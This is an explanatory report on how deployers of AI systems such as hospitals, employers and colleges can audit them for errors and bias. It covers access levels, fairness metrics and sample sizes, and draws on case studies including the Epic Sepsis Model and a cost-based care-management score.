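# Deployer access to AI system internals for auditing errors and bias

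## Who deploys AI systems and what there is to inspect

Deployer access to AI internals is the ability of an organisation that uses an AI system to examine the data and decisions that went into building it, the model itself, and the steps the running system takes on each case. Deployers such as hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies buy many of their systems from other firms. They answer to patients, applicants and regulators for the results, though they often cannot see how the systems produced them.

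In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates a patient's risk from data. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic health record, 68% had models from other outside firms and 55% had developed some themselves (a hospital can do all three). The 55% figure may overstate in-house development, since Richwine and colleagues suspect that most "self-developed" AI consists of commercial models that hospitals have modified.

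### The roles

This report uses the definitions of deployer and provider in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems in the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is any person or organisation, public or private, that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal use. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either definition, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, such as a hospital that writes its own risk score and uses it on its own wards.

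Another firm often sits between the company that trains a model and the organisation that uses the finished product. This firm, which the Act calls a downstream provider, integrates the model into its own system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company is now the provider of a recruiting system, though it did not train the underlying model and may know little about it. An employer that buys the tool is two steps removed from the people who could explain the ranking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of the bank Intesa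 Sanpaolo, points out that the downstream provider cannot give the deployer information that the model company has not shared.

A deployer can also become a provider and take on a provider's legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general system for a high-risk use such as screening job applicants.

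### One risk score, from design to retirement

A hospital might buy a risk score for surgical patients, like one Schnurr describes. The score uses test results and health records to estimate a patient's chance of dying or having a major complication within 30 days, and doctors use it to schedule and plan operations.

The provider first decides which patients the score is for and what it should predict. It has to define "major complication" as something a computer can find in a record, such as a return to the operating theatre. That entry is then the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. The provider also gathers records of past patients, usually from other hospitals. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a sales brochure is also evidence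 of what the score is for.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until its predictions fit the training data. Developers use a further set, which the Act calls validation data, to tune the settings that the algorithm does not learn. They hold back testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. Confusingly, hospitals and banks use "validation" to mean checking, on relevant data, that a finished system performs well enough for a stated use, and this is the kind of validation a deployer mostly needs.

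Hospital staff then install the score by connecting it to their record system, matching its inputs to local data fields, and choosing the threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. At this stage, a laboratory value in the wrong unit can make even a good model produce wrong scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review that covers hospital governance of AI, recommends that hospitals validate high-risk tools on their own representative data, examine subgroups separately, and plan in advance how to roll the system back. Once the score is in use, the review recommends that staff record the version, the clinically relevant input and output, and the clinician's reading of the score wherever it materially affects care, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

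Updates need their own records because an update to one system can degrade another that depends on it. In Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, the provider recalibrates the score on a larger and more recent population, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a ward alarm from a different vendor uses that score to set its alert thresholds, tighter for high-risk patients and looser for the rest. A high score now picks out a different mix of patients, so the alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr has no measurements for this example, but the mechanism is plausible.

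After the hospital eventually stops using the score, patients may still complain about decisions made years earlier. If the provider ran the model on its own servers and has since replaced it, the hospital can no longer run the old version and has only the logs to inspect.

Some industries already insist on a paper trail of this kind. US law obliges makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which documents the design's inputs, outputs, reviews, tests and changes at every stage of development. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, drew on that practice for a scheme in which each stage of an AI audit yields its own documents. Their auditors, though, were employees of the developer, who can see training data and intermediate versions of the model. For the hospital's risk score, a full set of records would look roughly like this:

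| Stage | Record it leaves | Who usually holds it | Question about errors or bias it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and data | Intended purpose, definition of the target variable, sources and labels of the data | Provider | Does the score predict what the hospital cares about, and do patients like the hospital's own appear in the data? |
| Training | Code, settings, training logs, weights | Provider | Which inputs drive the score, and does any of them stand in for race, sex or disability? |
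| Testing | Test results, overall and by group | Provider, with a summary for the buyer | How often was the score wrong before sale, and for whom? |
| Installation | Field mappings, threshold, local validation report | Hospital | Does the score do as well on local patients as in the provider's tests? |
| Use | Inputs, scores, versions, overrides, outcomes | Hospital, sometimes in part the provider | Are errors growing, or gathering in one group? |
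| Updating | Release notes, version number, tests before and after | Provider, and the hospital if it validates again | Did the change move errors from one group to another, or upset a connected system? |
| Retirement | Archived logs, last version, reason for withdrawal | Both | Can anyone still explain a past decision? |

### Levels of access

A deployer's access determines how many of those questions it can pursue. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual scale, which sorts auditing techniques by the access each one requires.

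Output-only, or "black-box", access lets a deployer send inputs to a system and read its outputs. The deployer can then run test sets and search for inputs that make the system fail. The search can be done by hand, with algorithms that try many variations, or by finding an input that makes another model fail and trying it on this one. A hospital, for example, could enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded sex, and compare the scores. Researchers disagree about how much such testing can establish.

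With partial internal access ("grey-box"), the deployer also sees some internal values, such as a language model's probabilities for each possible next word, or any neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues stress that there are many degrees of grey-box access. Even a small degree matters for the risk score. If the screen shows only "high" or "low", the underlying probability is an internal value, and without it the hospital cannot check whether predicted risks match what happens to patients.

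Full internal access ("white-box") lets the deployer read, run and alter the model, and compute its gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Auditors can use gradients to guide their search for failures instead of guessing. With the weights and activations, they can change the activations directly or try to identify which parts of the network produce a given result. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, which can reveal abilities that do not appear in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which auditors work through the provider's interface and, in their view, can do everything that full access allows except copy the weights.

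Access to development records, or "outside-the-box" access, is separate from this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which restates the scale, makes this separation explicit and specifies that full access includes partial access, which in turn includes output-only access. A provider could hand over the weights and keep the training data secret, or the reverse. With the records, a deployer can examine the data and the development method, read the source code, and aim its own tests at whatever the provider left untested. For example, a hospital that learns its score was developed from patient records at three big-city hospitals knows to check its rural patients first.

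Researchers use these labels differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" to mean having logs, prompts, document stores and records of the system's actions, but not the weights or the training data. Their typical grey-box investigator is a firm that deploys another company's model. Casper and colleagues would class much of this material as deployment details, which fall under outside-the-box access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore mean either activations or log files, so a buyer should have the items listed by name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access is patchy, so an investigator may have logs but not the system's standing instructions, or weights but not training data.

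Casper and colleagues wrote for outside auditors. Deployers are in a different position, which the literature tends to overlook. The table of auditors and their access in Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy's *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists internal teams, third-party auditors, regulators, outside researchers and users, but has no separate row for the deploying organisation. Unlike most outside auditors, the hospital knows its own patients, what the doctors did with each score and, after 30 days, who had a complication, but it does not have the model. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) finds the same split in systems that universities buy to spot struggling students. The vendor knows the input features, the training data and the optimisation target, the institution knows its students and its obligations to them, and the contract keeps the two sets of knowledge separate.

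Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed literature and law on AI hiring tools in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, and argue that no single party could audit the combined system even if all of them cooperated fully. That seems too strong, because full cooperation would presumably include giving one auditor everything. But they are right that the results are misleading when each party tests only its own part. A CV parser that shows no bias by itself can contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off, and the employer may be the only party that sees the combined results.

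### Errors, bias and how to count them

An error is an output that turns out to be wrong, such as when a surgical risk score marks a patient as high-risk and the operation goes smoothly, or misses a patient who then has a complication. Bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group. A poor score can be equally inaccurate for all groups without being biased. A score can also closely match the records and still be biased, if doctors recorded complications less often for one group of patients. Showing bias requires counts across many patients, because a single wrong score only shows an error.

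Suppose the hospital follows 2,000 patients in two groups of equal size. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complication, marked high-risk (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Complication, not marked (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| No complication, marked high-risk (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| No complication, not marked (true negatives) | 720 | 810 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |

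The score performs almost the same in both groups by three measures. It misclassifies 120 patients in group A and 110 in group B, for an overall accuracy of 88% and 89%. The true positive rate, the share of patients with complications whom the score marks, is 80% in both groups (160 of 200 in A and 80 of 100 in B). The false positive rate, the share of patients without complications whom it marks, is 10% in both (80 of 800 and 90 of 900).

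Precision is the share of marked patients who go on to have a complication. It is 67% in group A (160 of 240) and 47% in group B (80 of 170), so more than half the alarms in group B are false.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the score gives every marked patient a risk of 59% and every other patient 4%. Across the whole hospital, this is almost exactly right, since 240 of the 410 marked patients and 60 of the 1,590 others have complications. A provider that reports only overall calibration would therefore report that the score is well calibrated. But the score is wrong within the groups, because a marked patient in group A has a 67% risk and one in group B has a 47% risk, while the chart shows 59% for both.

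The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, here 24% for group A and 17% for group B. Sharma and Molamohammadi explain that under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, an employer has to show that its procedure is job-related if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 71% of group A's, so a hiring tool with these figures would fall below that threshold. A hospital may not want equal rates, because to reach 24% in group B it would have to mark 70 more patients, of whom at most 20 would have a complication.

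These measures pull apart because complications are twice as common in group A. Write *p* for the share of a group that has a complication, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but a different *p*, their precision must differ unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives. Better engineering can shrink the gap by reducing errors, but while errors remain, someone has to choose which measure to equalise. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was about this choice. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica cited unequal false positive rates as evidence of discrimination against Black defendants, and the developer answered that its scores were calibrated across groups.

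A deployer also needs the data to fill in the table. An employer can compute selection rates and the precision of its hires, but it cannot count false negatives because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The hospital sees what happens to patients the score did not flag, but when extra care prevents a complication in a flagged patient, it records a correct warning as a false alarm.

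## What testing the outputs can and cannot show

A deployer that sees only outputs can fill in a table like the surgical hospital's if it can link each score to what later happened to the person. Hospitals have done this most thoroughly with the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses health records to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, has about 41% of the US market for inpatient record systems, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and the hospital picks the threshold at which staff get an alert.

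### From scores to error rates

The cleanest first test is to run the system silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used silent scores from three hospitals around Boston. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did the same in the nine-hospital Mass General Brigham system. Once staff see the alerts, their reactions affect the data. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis counts those orders as signs of infection, so the alert may appear correct partly because it prompted them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis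 Prediction Model*, tested the model after it had gone live and list this as a weakness, although recorded sepsis rates at their sites had not changed.

The hospital then has to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores, from 198,494 hospital visits, against three standard definitions. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition US health authorities use for surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research, and 0.94 under the one behind Medicare's hospital quality reports. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report accurate AUCs for the same model that differ by 0.09 because they used different definitions.

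Each patient also has many scores, and the hospital must choose which to judge. Tuttle and colleagues compared two methods on 31,951 hospital stays. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the first method makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days) and so have less time to set off a false alarm. The second method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. Dutta and colleagues, whose hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, found a smaller drop in AUC, from 0.89 to 0.84.

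The hospital then applies its threshold, sorts the patients of each group into the four cells, and compares the rates. At a threshold of 25, the Boston hospitals' model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in patients under 34 (19 of 54). It also gave false alarms for 32% of the older patients who never had sepsis, against 1% of the younger ones. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was higher for the younger patients (0.87 against 0.75), so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the model served them better, even though it missed most of their sepsis cases.

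### How many cases a comparison needs

Many of these comparisons are based on few people. The same model caught 63% of the 775 White patients with sepsis and 60% of the 77 Black patients. Because there were so few Black patients, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 15 points against them. The data are compatible with either no difference or a serious one, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not be a good reason to stop looking for bias.

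A deployer can work out in advance how many cases it needs. For two groups of equal size, the number of actual cases in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [TPR₁(1 − TPR₁) + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)] / (TPR₁ − TPR₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). Telling a true positive rate of 90% from one of 85% therefore requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. Only people who have the condition count towards a true positive rate, so if 8% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 8,500 patients in each group. A group that makes up a tenth of its patients will reach that number only after the hospital has seen about 85,000 patients in total.

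Comparing rates closer to 50% takes more cases. To tell 60% from 65% when one group has ten times as many cases as the other, as in Boston, a hospital needs about 820 cases in the smaller group. The Boston hospitals recorded 77 Black patients with sepsis in 77 days, so they would need more than two years of data, by which time Epic might have updated the model. False positive rates are much easier to estimate precisely, because most patients do not have the condition.

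Checking many groups raises the risk of finding gaps that are due to chance. A deployer that runs 20 separate comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about one apparent gap even if the system treats everyone alike. It can limit this risk by deciding beforehand which groups and measures matter most, and by checking any unexpected gap on fresh data.

### When nobody recorded the group

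These tests require the deployer to know who belongs to which group. Mass General Brigham had no recorded race for 14% of visits. Leaving those patients out affects the results, since 2.1% of them had sepsis, compared with 3.3% of White patients. Employers and lenders often have no data on group membership, and in Europe a deployer also needs a legal basis for using it.

An auditor can estimate a missing attribute, for instance by guessing race from a surname and a postcode. Errors in the guesses usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the actual true positive rate is 90% in group A and 85% in group B, and 80% of the guesses are right for each label. Each labelled group then includes some people from the other, so the measured rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 85% = 89% for those labelled A and 86% for those labelled B. The gap shrinks from five points to three, and detecting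 it takes about 1,900 cases per group instead of 680.

That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their group, which may not be true. A method based on postcodes tends to mislabel people who live where few others of their group do, and these people may also differ from the rest of their group in income or health. The measured gap can then be too large or even reversed. Before relying on the guesses, a deployer can ask a sample of people to state their group and check how often the method is right, and for whom.

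New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so they must leave out applicants who did not state theirs. An employer with thousands of applicants may therefore have too few usable records for a statistically meaningful audit. In that case, the rules allow test data, such as invented applicants.

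### The Epic Sepsis Model in other hospitals

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 33% of those with sepsis (843 of 2,552), and about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had usually noticed the sepsis first, and the model identified only 183 cases in which a patient with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics.

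The researchers found this using only the model's outputs and their own records, but to explain it they needed to know how Epic had built the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the team, gave two reasons in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to identify past patients with sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

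Another clue was that version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered any treatment or test that suggested sepsis.

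Early scoring is harder for any model because there is less data. To allow for that, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. They suspect that the antibiotics input caused Epic's larger drop, but present this as a hypothesis. Someone with access to the model could have tested it by deleting the antibiotic terms and running the evaluation again, because version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

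Other hospitals got different results from the same model. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUC of 0.65, but AUCs at the nine hospitals in one of those studies ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. They report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 15% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. They suggest that the racial make-up of their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black, helps to explain the poor result. However, their data do not show this, because they published sepsis rates by race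 but not the alert's error rates by race.

Epic brought out version 2 in 2022, with a different type of model and the option for hospitals to train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat version 1 at all of them, but its performance still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
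| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of counted cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops on the ward, which would favour Emory and MetroHealth. A hospital can check that explanation against its own records.

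Epic told its customers that scores from a patient's first hour are unreliable until a blood count has come back, which is the basis for the last row of the table. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model warned of from 60% to about 42%. Without Epic's advice, a tester could have included the unreliable scores and misjudged the model, and the hospital would not have known that almost a third of its sepsis cases would get no useful warning.

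All four systems had also trained version 2 on their own past patients before the test, so their thresholds apply to four somewhat different models. The scores cannot show how much of the spread comes from the patients and how much from the training. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic does give its customers full details of how it developed version 2. They also repeated the Michigan timing test on it. The AUC stayed at 0.89 when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which is another early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

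### Why the measures conflict

Wong, Currey and colleagues also checked version 2 for bias by comparing AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The differences they found mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. Tuttle and colleagues described performance as similar across races, and by several measures it was. The true positive rate was 63% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, and 14% of alerts for White patients were correct, compared with 16% for Black patients. But 15% of White patients without sepsis got a false alarm, compared with 6% of Black patients without sepsis. Both groups had thousands of patients without sepsis, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

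Arithmetic explains most of it. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of actual cases that the system misses. With *p* again as the share of the group that has the condition, its base rate, the earlier formula for precision rearranges to

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose an alert has a precision of 0.6 and misses 30% of cases in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, where the base rate is 20%, it catches 140 of the 200 cases and raises 93 false alarms among the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 11.7%. In the second, where the base rate is 40%, it catches 280 of the 400 cases and raises 187 false alarms among the other 600 people, a rate of 31.1%. Healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, even though the alert's precision and sensitivity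 are the same in both groups.

In Boston, 3.9% of White patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays involved sepsis. This makes the first factor in the equation about twice as large for White patients, and small differences in the other two factors account for the rest of the gap in false positive rates. The hospitals could equalize the false positive rates by raising the threshold for White patients, but the model would then miss more of their sepsis cases.

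When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot have calibrated probabilities within each group and also equal true and false positive rates across groups. *Fairness Theatre* recounts two proofs of this, by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017. A deployer with the weights and the training data would still have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

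Access can help a deployer check whether the recorded base rates are accurate. If doctors order too few cultures and antibiotics for one group, the records will understate how often that group gets sepsis, and an output test that relies on those records will not reveal the error. The deployer would have to examine where the labels came from, both in its own data and in the provider's.

### Correcting scores from the outside

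A deployer that finds a gap but cannot change the model can still adjust the results, for example by using a different threshold for each group. *Fairness Theatre* tests six such corrections on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses an outside vendor's system to predict which new students will complete their programme, and advisers contact those it flags as at risk. The researchers could not run their experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as closed. One of the six corrections also used the college's input data to train a stand-in model.

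The final test used 42,138 held-back records. The table compares domestic students with international students, who were the smaller group. A student counts as struggling if they did not complete the programme, and as missed if the score did not flag them.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Flagged, domestic / international | Struggling students missed, domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
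| None | – | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| One new threshold for everybody | 942 | 21% / 8% | 50% / 56% |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 0 | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| Relabelling of borderline students by group | 1,141 | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% |
| Flipping of predictions with a high "bias score" | 76 | 24% / 9% | 44% / 55% |
| Replacement of some predictions by a stand-in model's | 706 | 24% / 4% | 44% / 77% |
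| Same flagging rate for each group | 15,485 | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% |

Only the last correction brought the flagging rates close together, and it did so by flagging more than half of all students. It flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed, up from 2%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

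Two corrections, the relabelling and the stand-in method, widened the gap. As the researchers had programmed them, both assumed that the smaller group, international students, was the disadvantaged one. But the score already predicted success for 92% of international students and only 76% of domestic ones, so the corrections favoured the group that was already ahead. This could hurt struggling international students, because advisers do not contact students who are predicted to succeed. The stand-in method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students who were missed from 56% to 77%.

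The researchers then ran both methods again, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The stand-in method changed nothing. The relabelling now narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 points to 9, but it also raised the share of struggling domestic students who were missed from 44% to 50%.

The results for sex show that a fairness measure can improve while the system misses more of the people who are struggling. The "bias score" method made the system almost equally good at recognising women and men who would succeed (99.8% and 99.5%) by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. The phrase "fairness theatre" refers to such cases, where the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect people get worse.

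The study simulates procurement limits at one college, and the researchers cannot confirm that their replica's predictions match the vendor's. It also does not compare its methods with corrections inside the model, so it does not show that more access would have produced fairer results. Such corrections would face the same conflict between measures. The assumption about group size was in the researchers' own code, not the vendor's, and they discovered its effect by examining outputs. A college that used one of these methods could and should run the same check.

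### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that output tests are not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. They cannot study the parts of a system separately, and a filter on the outputs may hide faults in the underlying model. When they do find a failure, they can learn little from the output about its cause or how to fix it.

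Cen and Alur argue that auditors need, at minimum, access to a model's outputs. Testing the trained model establishes how it behaves. Access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights can also reveal problems, but it cannot establish how a particular model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Output testing also exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test after the provider changes the design. Cen and Alur add that it works better on AI than on people, because recruiters who know that an auditor is watching can change how they judge applications, whereas a model's results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

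That guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the system in use, with the same version, inputs and threshold. The sepsis studies show why this matters, since each health system in the 2026 comparison effectively had its own model. A deployer can meet this condition more easily than most auditors because it can test the system its staff rely on.

Like Casper and colleagues, Cen and Alur accept that output tests have limits. They say these tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a court may need to know both. The two papers disagree about how much more auditors should ask for. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the model's internals and the development records. Cen and Alur would have the auditor first frame the audit as a statistical hypothesis, then work out what evidence is needed to test it and request that much. They think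 access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

Whether testing the outputs is enough depends on what the deployer has to decide. Outputs were enough to show that version 1 of the sepsis model did little for Michigan's patients, and the hospital could have switched it off for that reason. But anyone who wanted to repair the model would have needed to know about the billing codes and the antibiotics.

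Some deployers lack even the minimum access that Cen and Alur describe, which includes the ability to submit inputs of their choice. A hospital that receives scores only for its real patients cannot enter the same patient twice with a different recorded sex. If a hospital can run this test and the score changes, the model is using that field. An unchanged score does not rule out bias because, as *Fairness Theatre* points out, postcode, first language and source of funding can carry some of the same information as a protected attribute. To learn whether any of them does so in a given model, the deployer has to examine the model's inputs and training data.

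## Inspecting training data, prediction targets and design decisions

Different development records expose different faults. In the surgical risk score, the faults might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Record | Fault it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the target variable | Wrong target | The score predicts returns to the operating theatre, so it ignores complications that doctors treat on the ward |
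| How people or software made the labels | Biased labels | Doctors wrote down complications less often for patients who spoke another language |
| Who is in the data | Under-representation | Hardly any patients came from rural hospitals |
| Inputs, and when staff record them | Leaked outcomes | One input is an intensive-care code that staff enter only after something has gone wrong |
| Inputs, and what they correlate with | Proxies for protected attributes | Postcode carries much of the same information as race |
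| Test results | Known weaknesses | The provider found that the score misses half the complications in patients over 80 |

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

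The researchers had the score's inputs, outputs and target variable, along with the patients' later costs and health. Their analysis did not require the weights. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

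The team compared the costs and health of Black and White patients who had the same score. Their costs were similar. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

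Both results hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

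To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict. A real model would have to forecast those illnesses, so it would probably produce a smaller increase.

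Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the score would have seemed to favour them.

The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
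|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might still choose the cost model. Obermeyer and colleagues call that choice reasonable but note that care management programmes do not reduce costs overall.

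Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch bad scores should check whether they are catching them.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product.

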